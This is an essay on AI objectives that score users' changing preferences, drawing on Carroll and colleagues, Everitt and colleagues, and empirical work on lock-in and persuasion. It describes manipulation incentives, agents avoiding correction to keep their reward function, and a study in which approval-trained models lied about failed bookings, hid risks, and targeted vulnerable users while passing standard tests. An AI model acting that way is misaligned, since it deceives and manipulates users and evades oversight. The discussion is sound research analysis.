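Frank's wife could wait until the week of the party to decide which of his wishes counted, but the people who build an AI assistant have to decide much earlier. This is because they train it with a rule that scores every course of events as better or worse, and the rule has to use the user's wants at some particular time. Engineers call this rule an objective. An optimizer is a system that looks for the actions with the highest expected score.

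An optimizer may do things its designers never thought of. If a cleaning robot gets a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up, it can score well by tipping out the bin and starting again. So to find out what an objective rewards, we have to ask which behaviour would score best, whatever the designers intended. Real systems optimize imperfectly and may never find that behaviour, but more capable ones are more likely to.

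### A model in which wants can change

Most methods of training AI on human preferences represent what a person wants with a single reward function, which assigns a number to each step based on the situation, what the AI does and what happens next. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that this cannot represent a change of mind. They start from a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the AI does. They then add the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person would rate a step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

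The same step can now get several ratings, which we can set out in a table like Bykvist's, with a column for each step instead of each period of life. Choosing an objective means choosing which cells to add up.

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. A policy is a complete plan for what the AI will do in any situation. Somebody then has to choose between the earlier self's ratings and the later self's. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. The mathematics of changing wants is therefore no great obstacle, but it doesn't determine whose ratings to use.

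Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could avoid the choice by finding out what a person really wants underneath all the changes. Designers would have to correct every bias in people's answers, or question people who were fully informed and had no biases. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from the person at the time. One drawback is that the effects of a bad night's sleep can be mistaken for a change in what the person wants.

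### Alice's request

A simple choice is to learn what the person wants at the start and go by that throughout. This gives the initial-reward objective:

U = Σₜ R₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the AI does, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. R₀ is the reward function the person has at the start, and the sum covers all the steps the AI plans for. In the table, the sum includes only the top row.

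Carroll and colleagues think one common training method may amount to scoring by present or past wants. In this method, engineers first learn a reward function from people's ratings and then train a system to score well by it over many steps. The researchers offer this as only one interpretation, and think chatbots are usually trained in ways closer to other objectives. An assistant that worked from an old profile of its user would be a clearer case.

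The paper opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. An assistant with the initial-reward objective should refuse, because fast food scores badly by the wants she had when she made the first request.

That is what Alice asked for. Her first request was plainly meant to hold even if she later stopped wanting it, and Brandt's sceptic, who feared he would weaken on his deathbed, might have liked such an assistant. But the assistant would also refuse if Alice had thought carefully about her life and decided she would rather enjoy her food.

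The objective does allow for some changes. R₀ rates situations, so if Alice wanted healthy food only while she was ill, the assistant can order the burger once she has recovered. The objective does less well with wants that are meant to count only if they last. Suppose she asks on Sunday to go swimming on Friday if she still feels like it. The formula doesn't account for whether she still does unless the designers make her later wants part of the situation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions in their model cannot rate a change from one set of wants to another. As it stands, then, the initial-reward objective treats every want as if Alice had added "even if I change my mind", which people rarely mean about everyday choices such as lunch.

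### How a motive to freeze wants arises

The assistant gains nothing directly by changing Alice's wants, because nothing it does to them can alter R₀. If it talked her into loving lettuce, each salad would score the same as before, whereas an objective that rated each salad by what she wanted at the time would score it higher. But scoring by R₀ can still give the assistant a reason to interfere with her wants, by rewarding it for keeping them fixed.

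Carroll and colleagues reject this inference because people act on what they want. Alice can order food elsewhere, cancel a delivery or switch the assistant off, and if she stops caring about her health, she will probably do one of these. Her later wants therefore affect the score through what she does.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the assistant plans for ten periods, each worth 10 by Alice's present wants. There is a 30 per cent chance that she will change her mind after the fifth period and abandon the plan, and the remaining periods will then be worth nothing by her present wants. If the assistant does nothing about this, its expected score is

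0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85

If the assistant can make sure that Alice doesn't change her mind, it scores 100 minus the points it loses by preventing the change. Prevention is therefore worthwhile if it loses fewer than 15 points. That limit is the chance of a change multiplied by the number of periods left and the loss in each (0.3 × 5 × 10). If the assistant planned for a hundred periods instead of ten, the limit would be 285. With ten periods, if Alice would keep up half the plan even after changing her mind, the limit would fall to 7.5.

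Many easy ways of preventing a change would look harmless. The assistant could remind Alice of her diagnosis whenever she wavered, or fail to mention a new study that found her diet made little difference. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as giving an influence incentive if every policy that scores best changes how the person's wants would otherwise have developed. So keeping Alice's wants as they are counts as influencing her if they would otherwise have changed.

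Anything Alice minds at the start lowers the score for preventing her wants from changing. If she hates being managed, R₀ can assign −20 to managing her, and prevention is no longer worthwhile. Parfit's present-aim theorist could make a similar point, since a person can presently want to remain free to change their mind. A careful designer could therefore get much better conduct out of this objective, but would need to know how Alice rates every method of keeping her as she is, including those she would never notice.

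The assistant's motive to keep Alice's wants fixed also depends on her power to interfere. If the assistant did all her shopping and she had no other way to get food, her change of mind would not hinder the plan, and the assistant would have no reason to prevent it. Alice could want burgers for the rest of her life and never get one. This is also lock-in, because the assistant keeps acting on her old wants after they have changed.

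Carroll and colleagues also describe a robot that stops a new taste from forming. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a robot and a human player make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and earns 25 points. At first the player enjoys only delivering soups, which gives her one extra point each time. But doing a job makes her like it more, and after putting a single onion in a pot she would like both jobs equally. She might then leave more deliveries to the robot, which would lower the score as measured by her original wants. So the robot has a reason to block her if she goes to the onions.

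Judging by the numbers in this thought experiment, the robot's motive to block the player could be weak. Losing one soup would mean losing 25 points plus the extra point for delivering it, so blocking her would be worth a lost soup only if it saved more than 26 later deliveries. In a short game, the robot should block her only when it would lose almost no points by doing so.

### When a system expects its objective to change

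Designers could respond by updating the objective regularly. If the assistant relearned Alice's wants every week, it would not act on any one snapshot of them for long. Whether this helps depends on how the assistant plans between updates.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function can change while they work. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program that calculates the reward mistakenly gives it for rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that change the program's settings.

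An agent that maximises the reward it will receive changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, and then collects both. To prevent this, Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. Such an agent gains nothing by manipulating its later reward function, because it doesn't use that function to judge its present plan.

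However, the agent will follow the new function after the update. Suppose it takes this into account. By its present function, rocks are good, so it would be bad if it later removed the rocks to make room for diamonds. It therefore keeps away from the user and goes on gathering rocks.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only goal such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The assumptions are that the function does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world works, and rates only states of the world, not later reward functions. Without the second assumption, for example, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

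The motive is stronger here than in Alice's first case, where the assistant had a reason to prevent a change only because Alice might interfere. This agent expects to undo its present work itself, so it has a reason to prevent the update even if the user would never interfere. It is like the young man who gives away an inheritance to keep it from his older self. An assistant that learned Alice's wants from a weekly questionnaire could do something similar by always sending the questionnaire just after she had seen her doctor.

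Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the coming update and chooses each action as if it would keep following its present reward function forever. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds. They show that the agent has no goal to influence its reward function, provided that the function doesn't affect the world directly and rates only states of the world. The disadvantage is that the agent won't protect the function from accidents.

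This result is reassuring about a computer program but much less so about a person's wants, which affect the world directly because people act on them. An assistant that ignored its own updates could still foresee that Alice, once she no longer cared about her health, would get her burgers from someone else. Preventing that change would still be worth up to 15 to the assistant, so it would try to influence her rather than interfere with the questionnaire.

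Updates to the reward function can also come too late. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked in someone's wants, the person may sincerely ask for more of the same. The new reward function will then match the old one, and the designers will see no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### Putting old wants back

Scoring an assistant by a snapshot of someone's wants can reward it for reversing a change as well as for preventing one. Suppose Alice does change her mind after the fifth period. By her old wants, the five remaining periods are now worth nothing, but they would be worth 50 if she changed back. The assistant should therefore give up as much as 50 in value for a sure way of restoring her old wants. Preventing the change was worth only 15, because the loss was not yet certain.

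In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he later loses interest in conspiracy theories by chance, the best-scoring policy shows them to him until he wants them again. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot is trained on the initial wants of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may encourage this thinking, even if he would have come to question it on his own.

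This goes well beyond anything defenders of past desires have argued for. Dorsey thinks that Parfit's donor has some reason to go on paying for Venice after he has stopped caring about it, but it doesn't follow that anybody should make him care again. An assistant that scored everything by his original wants would make him care again if that were the easiest way to keep the payments coming.

### When old wants reward new ones

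Sometimes the best way to satisfy a person's original wants is to change those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a poet who loses his desire to write as he gets older. In their version, Derek will hate being a poet once he becomes one. At the start he isn't writing, although poetry is his greatest ambition and he wants it even if it won't make him happy. Judged by his initial wants, his AI assistant should motivate him to begin and then keep encouraging him indefinitely. Every further step scores −10 by the wants he will have as a poet.

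The assistant thus pushes Derek's wants away from the snapshot it serves. His dislike of poetry is a side effect, since the assistant would do just as well if he enjoyed it. In another of their examples, which they admit is less plausible, the assistant changes a man's want in order to satisfy his original one. The man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims to. If an assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink the two he originally wanted. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his old wants, but his score by his new ones is −5.

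So the initial-reward objective rewards whichever later wants best serve the original ones, even if they differ from them. This is much like MacIntosh's rule for when rational people should change their values. But MacIntosh's prisoner applies the rule to himself, while Derek's assistant applies it to Derek, who can't get it to reconsider once he has changed. Keeping wants fixed is likely to be more common than replacing them because, as Forrester observed, losing a want usually makes the thing wanted less likely to happen.

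### Evidence that AI entrenches opinions and values

Researchers have recently studied whether people who use AI tend to get stuck with the opinions or values they already have, either because an assistant's objective rewards keeping them fixed or for any other reason.

A simulation comes closest to testing an assistant that relies on past wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. In the model, social conditions favour certain values, and the favoured values drift over time. People learn from experience, which moves them towards the favoured values, and they are also drawn towards the values of their neighbours. Each assistant keeps a running average of what its user has valued, and its influence pulls the user back towards that average. For a single user and a steady drift, the distance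 by which the user's values trail behind is

lag = (d ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Here d is the speed of the drift, w is how fast the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. α and λ both default to 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If α rises to 0.4, the lag is five times what it would be without an assistant.

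Tomašev and colleagues also tested a sudden, extreme shift in the favoured values. With a pull of 0.1, people adapted quickly. With a pull of 0.5, they stayed far behind but kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model use an assistant less only when it disagrees with them, and these assistants were as out of date as their users. The researchers call this a trust trap. Drawing on Pettigrew, they also remark that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to future ones.

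The simulation uses no data from people. Its designers built in the pull towards past values, so it shows what would follow from such a pull, not whether real assistants exert one. It also counts people as doing well when their values fit social conditions, although its designers grant that resisting a social trend can be morally necessary. When social conditions drift steadily, the assistants only delay change, because people's values end up moving as fast as the values those conditions favour. But if people's values also shape social conditions, the whole society changes more slowly. In that case, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, the assistants at their default settings reduce the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside pressures alone would produce.

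Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a cause that doesn't require a personal profile. Chatbots learn from people and people learn from chatbots, but each treats the other as an independent source. A person's opinion can therefore come back to him looking like somebody else's confirmation of it. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity, and the group locks in a false answer when

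users × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

Trust of 1 means giving another's reported belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, values slightly above 0.1 for both kinds of trust are enough for lock-in. According to the paper, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large group does not guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking and other independent evidence also work against it.

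They then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people converged on a view near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, who may adopt an authority's view less readily than a language model does.

Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. They expected variety to decline over time, and the trend to turn downwards whenever a model trained on newer human data replaced the old one. Variety did decline among GPT-4 users, but it increased among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all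 three replacements they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When they looked at the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who those users were, the estimated effect on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

The paper presents this evidence as preliminary and leaves the cause of the drops uncertain. They may have occurred because a new model is useful for different things. What people ask a chatbot about is also a poor guide to whether their wants are fixed. Someone who asks it only about politics may be changing her mind about religion at church.

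The double counting may be partly correctable. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use records of where each report came from. After eight retellings of the same evidence, the models' confidence drifted about 90 per cent less than it did with ordinary training on the task. But the method depends on someone supplying the records, and people seldom say where they got an opinion.

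Some experiments have found that AI hardens the views people already hold. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, which is a small effect. The paper's explanation is that a chatbot can choose examples that fit the user's guess instead of ones that might refute it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people, in which chatbots that endorsed what people had done in a conflict made them less willing to repair it. This finding is closer to the worry about Alice because it concerns what people intend to do.

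Other experiments suggest that the influence is slight or brief. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people's opinions hardly changed after they debated with a chatbot. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with any of three commercial chatbots moved people's reported values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to a control group, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next phase of the experiment. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked chatbots for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. This counts a little against the idea that a stored profile keeps people's wants fixed, although the study was mostly about how they saw and used AI.

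Lock-in is especially hard to detect in short experiments because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. If someone's opinion doesn't change during a debate, the chatbot may have kept it in place, or it may be that it would have stayed the same anyway. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without AI, probably for years. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the long-run effects on human behaviour as "genuinely unknown" and questions whether there is still an AI-free baseline to compare them with. The comparison will get harder as people who don't use AI become fewer and less like those who do.

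## How scoring by later wants rewards changing them

Alice's assistant refused to order her a burger because it scored everything by what she had wanted at the start. A designer who dislikes this could score by her later wants instead. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing Alice's worries about her health led to more satisfaction than constantly urging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, ignores her first request and helps her go on eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

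### Two ways of counting later wants

The real-time-reward objective scores each step by the wants the person has at that step and adds up the scores:

U = Σₜ Rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The final-reward objective scores every step by the wants the person has at the end:

U = Σₜ R_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here Rₜ is the person's reward function at step t, and R_H is the one she has after the last of the H steps. The other symbols mean what they did in the initial-reward objective. In the table of ratings from the last section, the initial-reward objective adds up the top row, the real-time-reward objective the diagonal, and the final-reward objective the bottom row.

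The assistant's actions can alter Rₜ and R_H, but not R₀. It can therefore score well either by giving Alice more of what she wants or by getting her to want what it can easily give her, and neither formula distinguishes between the two.

Real-time scoring is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it, and final scoring is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think that both resemble methods already in use. Some recommender systems learn by trial and error to maximise clicks or viewing over many steps, and each click comes from the user as he is at that moment, so their training resembles real-time scoring. Chatbots often learn from ratings that people give after reading a whole answer, which is closer to final scoring. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because the rater is often a paid annotator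 and not the user. Training then rewards the system for influencing the annotator's opinion of the answer, for example by flattery or by sounding authoritative.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the last section, Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted. Suppose instead that he starts with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Judged by his natural wants, showing them scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and judged by his new wants, showing them scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. If the system does nothing, his natural wants return.

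| Steps | Always do nothing (either objective) | Always show, real-time scoring | Always show, final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

With real-time scoring, the system gets a higher score by converting Bob if it plans for three steps or more. With final scoring, it does so even if it plans for a single step, because the converted Bob is the only judge and he approves of the conversion.

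Real-time scoring also rewards keeping Bob converted. If the system stopped showing him conspiracy theories, it would score −100 for that step and 10 for each step afterwards, instead of the 100 per step it could get by continuing. So an objective that rewards replacing someone's wants can also reward keeping the new ones in place.

A critic could say that these numbers understate how much Bob minds. If he rated the first step at −1,000, converting him would give a higher total only from the thirteenth step. But to rule out conversion, he would have to lower his rating whenever the system planned further ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end. The ratings would become bids and no longer measure how much either Bob cares. The real-time sum makes sense only if the two Bobs' numbers are on a common scale, the same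 assumption Pettigrew had to work hard to justify.

Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has exercised she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her, and few would think the other system should convert Bob. But a formula that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. If converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, the reason must be something the numbers don't include, such as how the change comes about or whether the new wants are worth having.

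### When a change of wants pays

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is not isolated. Their theorem covers situations with two possible sets of wants, in which the result of every action is certain and a change from the first set to the second is permanent. (Bob's case falls just outside it, because he can change back.) In these situations, the real-time-reward objective gives an influence incentive if the system plans far enough ahead and could sustain a higher long-run average score per step after the change, as judged by the new wants, than it could without changing the person's wants.

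The proof relies on the system incurring the loss from the change only once. As the number of steps grows, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, even if the total loss is very large. The gap between the two averages stays the same, so it eventually exceeds the loss per step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can satisfy a woman's present wants at a score of 4 per period. It could also give her new wants and satisfy those at 9 per period, but only after one unpleasant period that she would rate at −8.

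| Periods | Leave her alone | Convert her, real-time scoring | Convert her, final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 36 |
| 10 | 40 | 73 | 90 |

Compared with leaving her alone, conversion loses 12 in the first period and gains 5 in each later one, so real-time scoring rewards it once the total covers at least four periods. The last column is calculated as if, once converted, she would rate every period at 9, including the one she hated at the time, so final scoring rewards conversion from the first period.

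If an assistant scored this way plans for the rest of a person's life, it gains more, other things being equal, by changing the wants of the young than those of the old, because there is more time to satisfy the new wants. With these numbers, it would leave alone anyone who had only three periods to live.

The theorem doesn't imply that real-time scoring always rewards changing people. Derek, the man who wants to be a poet but would hate it, is safer under real-time scoring than under the initial-reward objective. He would dislike each step he spent writing, which would lower the score, so the assistant scores highest by leaving him alone.

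Derek fares worse under final scoring. The highest-scoring policy is to keep him writing until just before the end and then stop, so that he is back to his old ambition when the scoring takes place. He would then approve of years he hated while living them. Few people would call this helping Derek, even though it satisfies the preferences he has at the end, which are the only ones that count towards the score.

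The theorem is also limited because new wants can wear off. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving a person alone scores 1 per step. Changing his wants scores -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, and then one less each step after that. Real-time scoring rewards the change only if the system plans for between 6 and 15 steps. With fewer steps, the later scores don't make up for the first two, and with more, the low scores at the end cancel the gain. Planning further ahead can therefore remove the incentive to change his wants as well as create it.

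### Adding desires that are easy to fulfil

A designer could avoid letting any single moment decide the score by using the lifetime sum from the discussion of Bricker and Parfit, which weights every desire a person ever has by its strength and duration. But an optimizer could still raise this total by adding new wants, without replacing any the person already has.

Suppose a woman wants to play the cello well, with a strength of 6, and has an even chance of succeeding. Success and failure cancel out on average, so this desire contributes nothing to the sum. With a year of patient help, an assistant could raise her chance to 80 per cent, which would add 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 for each year she has the desire. Or it could use the time to give her five new desires of strength 2 for things that will happen anyway, such as the arrival of a daily message. That would add 10 a year, so the sum favours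 the messages. (These numbers are also invented.)

The sum also rewards removing desires. If the woman's chance of success were only 20 per cent, her ambition would contribute −3.6 a year, and the assistant would score higher by talking her out of it. The years she had already held the ambition would still count, which partly protects long-held desires. But a young woman has few such years behind her, and new desires could add to the total over the many years ahead.

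Parfit's addictive drug was a case of this kind, and Forrester's desire machine, which makes a person want whatever happens, is the extreme case. Both are much less far-fetched as predictions of what an optimizer would do if its objective were the sum and it could change people's desires than as objections to a theory of wellbeing. They can seem far-fetched as objections because nobody offers people such drugs or machines for their own good.

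The kitchen game from the last section gives the robot a mild incentive of this kind. If the player came to enjoy adding onions instead of delivering soups, she could get three extra points per soup instead of one. With either real-time or final scoring, the robot therefore has a reason to block her from the plates, not the onions, until she gives up and starts adding onions. This incentive is also weak, because the change adds at most 2 points per soup. If blocking her meant making one fewer soup, worth 26 points, the robot would gain overall only if the change affected more than 13 later soups.

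### The diagonal rule as a target

Adding up the diagonal is very close to what Bykvist recommends for comparing possible lives. An optimizer that chooses among policies also chooses among lives, and real-time scoring picks the life that the person would rate most highly as she lived it. But Bykvist's number for each possible life represents a single attitude to the whole life, not a sum of ratings. He also rejects adding up the diagonal of his table for times to get the value of a whole life. The real-time-reward objective therefore makes his rule an optimization target and applies it more widely than he would.

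In an example from Carroll and colleagues, being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0 under a person's original wants. The scores are 25 and 20 under the wants that the influence would produce. Both sets of wants favor leaving her alone, by the same margin. But both options score higher under the second set, so real-time scoring rewards changing her if the system plans for two steps or more.

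Clara's case has the same pattern, and there Bykvist gave priority to how much she would like her life over her unanimous preference for marriage. Carroll and colleagues think an AI system should respect what all of a person's wants agree on, so they take their example as a reason to doubt real-time scoring. Both views can be right, because Bykvist is asking what would be good for Clara, while Carroll and colleagues are asking what a system may do to someone. For example, a friend who knew that Clara would be happier single still should not break off her engagement.

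A more damaging problem is that Bykvist assumes the attitudes being compared are equally autonomous, rational and informed. This may be roughly true of a woman who sails in her twenties and gardens in her seventies, but a designer can't rely on it when an optimizer produces the attitudes. In effect, training tries out many ways of getting high ratings and keeps those that work. Some of them inform people or give them new experiences, while others hide things from them, wear them down or play on their loneliness. The score doesn't reflect which method produced the rating, so training favors manipulation whenever it is easier than persuasion.

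The ratings also become worse evidence. A gardener who says she loves her life usually gives us good reason to believe that it suits her, but much less reason if a system picked her from thousands of possible gardeners because she would say so.

Ignoring every want that an AI system has helped to form would be too strict. A good music teacher changes what pupils want to listen to, and we still count their love of Bach. A designer could follow Bykvist's suggestion that an attitude's origin may affect its weight, and discount wants that arose in the wrong way. But the designer would then have to measure autonomy, and the system would score higher by producing wants that passed the test.

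Moreno's lifetime total counts every cell of the table, but that doesn't solve the problem either. It means the later steps are also scored by Bob's natural wants. Suppose the system converts him and plans for three steps. Those steps score −300 in total by his natural wants, which he has at one step, and 300 by his new wants, which he has at the other two. The lifetime total is therefore −300 + 300 + 300 = 300, while doing nothing would score only 90. As before, conversion scores higher than doing nothing from the third step, because the system controls how many times the new wants are counted.

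The final-reward objective corresponds to the rule about a person's last desires, which Brandt had already rejected. His counterexample was a late wish to have lived differently, but he had in mind a wish that arose on its own. If a system can gain by producing the wish, there is even less reason to let the wish decide.

### What models learn from users' approval

A system may never find the policy that scores best, so we also need to know what happens in training. Researchers first studied this in simulated recommender systems (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2022; Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies as showing that maximising user feedback creates incentives to influence people in harmful ways. Because programmers decide how simulated users change, such studies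 can show that an optimizer will exploit changeable tastes, but not how changeable real tastes are.

Williams and colleagues did a similar experiment with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose makers had trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Over several rounds, training made the replies that users liked more likely and the others less likely. In each of the four settings, some harmful reply could win approval.

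In all four, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who said they badly wanted to do something like take drugs, and to agree strongly with whatever users seemed to believe when they asked about politics. Both cases show that chasing approval can do harm, but they are closer to lock-in than to conversion because the model was backing wants or opinions that people already had.

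The other two settings come closer to changing what people want. In one, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the user much more likely to go ahead. The designers had stipulated that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic. In the other, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model often learned to lie that it had made the booking. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Casting doubt in this way is a small but clear case of a system working to remove a want it can't satisfy.

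The researchers then tried to prevent the damage by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

In a further test, only 2 per cent of users seeking therapy would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A company that checked only how its chatbot treated the average user would probably find nothing wrong.

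These results are good evidence that training on approval can find manipulative strategies when they exist, but weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people want. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and added little harm. The prediction about long horizons remains open because their training method may have been too weak to test it. All the users were also simulated, so we don't know how many real people would respond the same way.

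### How far AI can move real people

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective gives no influence incentive if the system cannot change the person's wants. If it can, changing them may or may not raise the system's score. How much AI affects real people is therefore a separate question from whether an objective would reward that effect.

A single conversation can have a large effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven leading models, and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in experiments like these, researchers arrange the persuasive conversation, which people may never have in ordinary life.

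Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one much like commercial chatbots and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

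| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point estimate is small enough that the true effect on support could be zero. Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument, since people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded.

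The effect may also fade. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. These groups weren't random, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

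This is evidence against the fear that chatbots can quietly change people's opinions through everyday use. It is weaker evidence about Alice or Bob. The chatbot was following an instruction to be discreet, and nobody had trained it to find whatever worked. It argued about a single policy, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing what they want from life. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use an assistant. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change, so deeper desires may be harder to shift.

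An optimizer would also use open persuasion if that scored better over the whole period. The experiment hints that open persuasion would score lower at first. A program that predicts which replies people prefer compared covert and openly persuasive answers to the same messages, and it scored the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher. Open persuasion is therefore a little like the bad first period in the illustration, since people like it less at the time but it may win them over.

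We can extend that illustration by supposing that an attempt at conversion still loses 12 points but often fails, leaving the woman's wants as they were. If it works 21 times in 100, each later period gains 1.05 points on average, and real-time scoring rewards the attempt from the thirteenth period instead of the fourth. If it works once in 100 times, scoring rewards it only from the 242nd. (We took these chances from the sizes of the two shifts in opinion. They are not estimates of how often anyone's wants would change.) But a passing remark should lose far fewer than 12 points. If it lost 0.1, scoring would reward it from the fourth period even with one success in 100. A low chance of success delays the point at which scoring rewards influence, but it doesn't remove the incentive if the attempt also loses few points.

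In the experiment, people in the covert group were more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations. If a real-time objective lost points whenever someone left, those losses might outweigh what the covert remarks gained, but an objective that scored only the people who stayed would not count them.

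## Objectives designed to reward neither

An assistant gains by influencing a person's wants only if that influence affects its score. Designers could therefore try to keep the influence from affecting the score, or forbid it outright. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three score by the person's initial, current or final wants, and the other five are meant to avoid rewarding either lock-in or conversion.

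### Looking only one step ahead

The myopic objective scores each action by its immediate result, according to what the person wants at that step. It protects Bob as long as he doesn't like conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 immediately, doing nothing scores 10, and the objective doesn't count the later rewards from converting him. Some kinds of influence also take several steps, so a system trained on single steps will never learn them.

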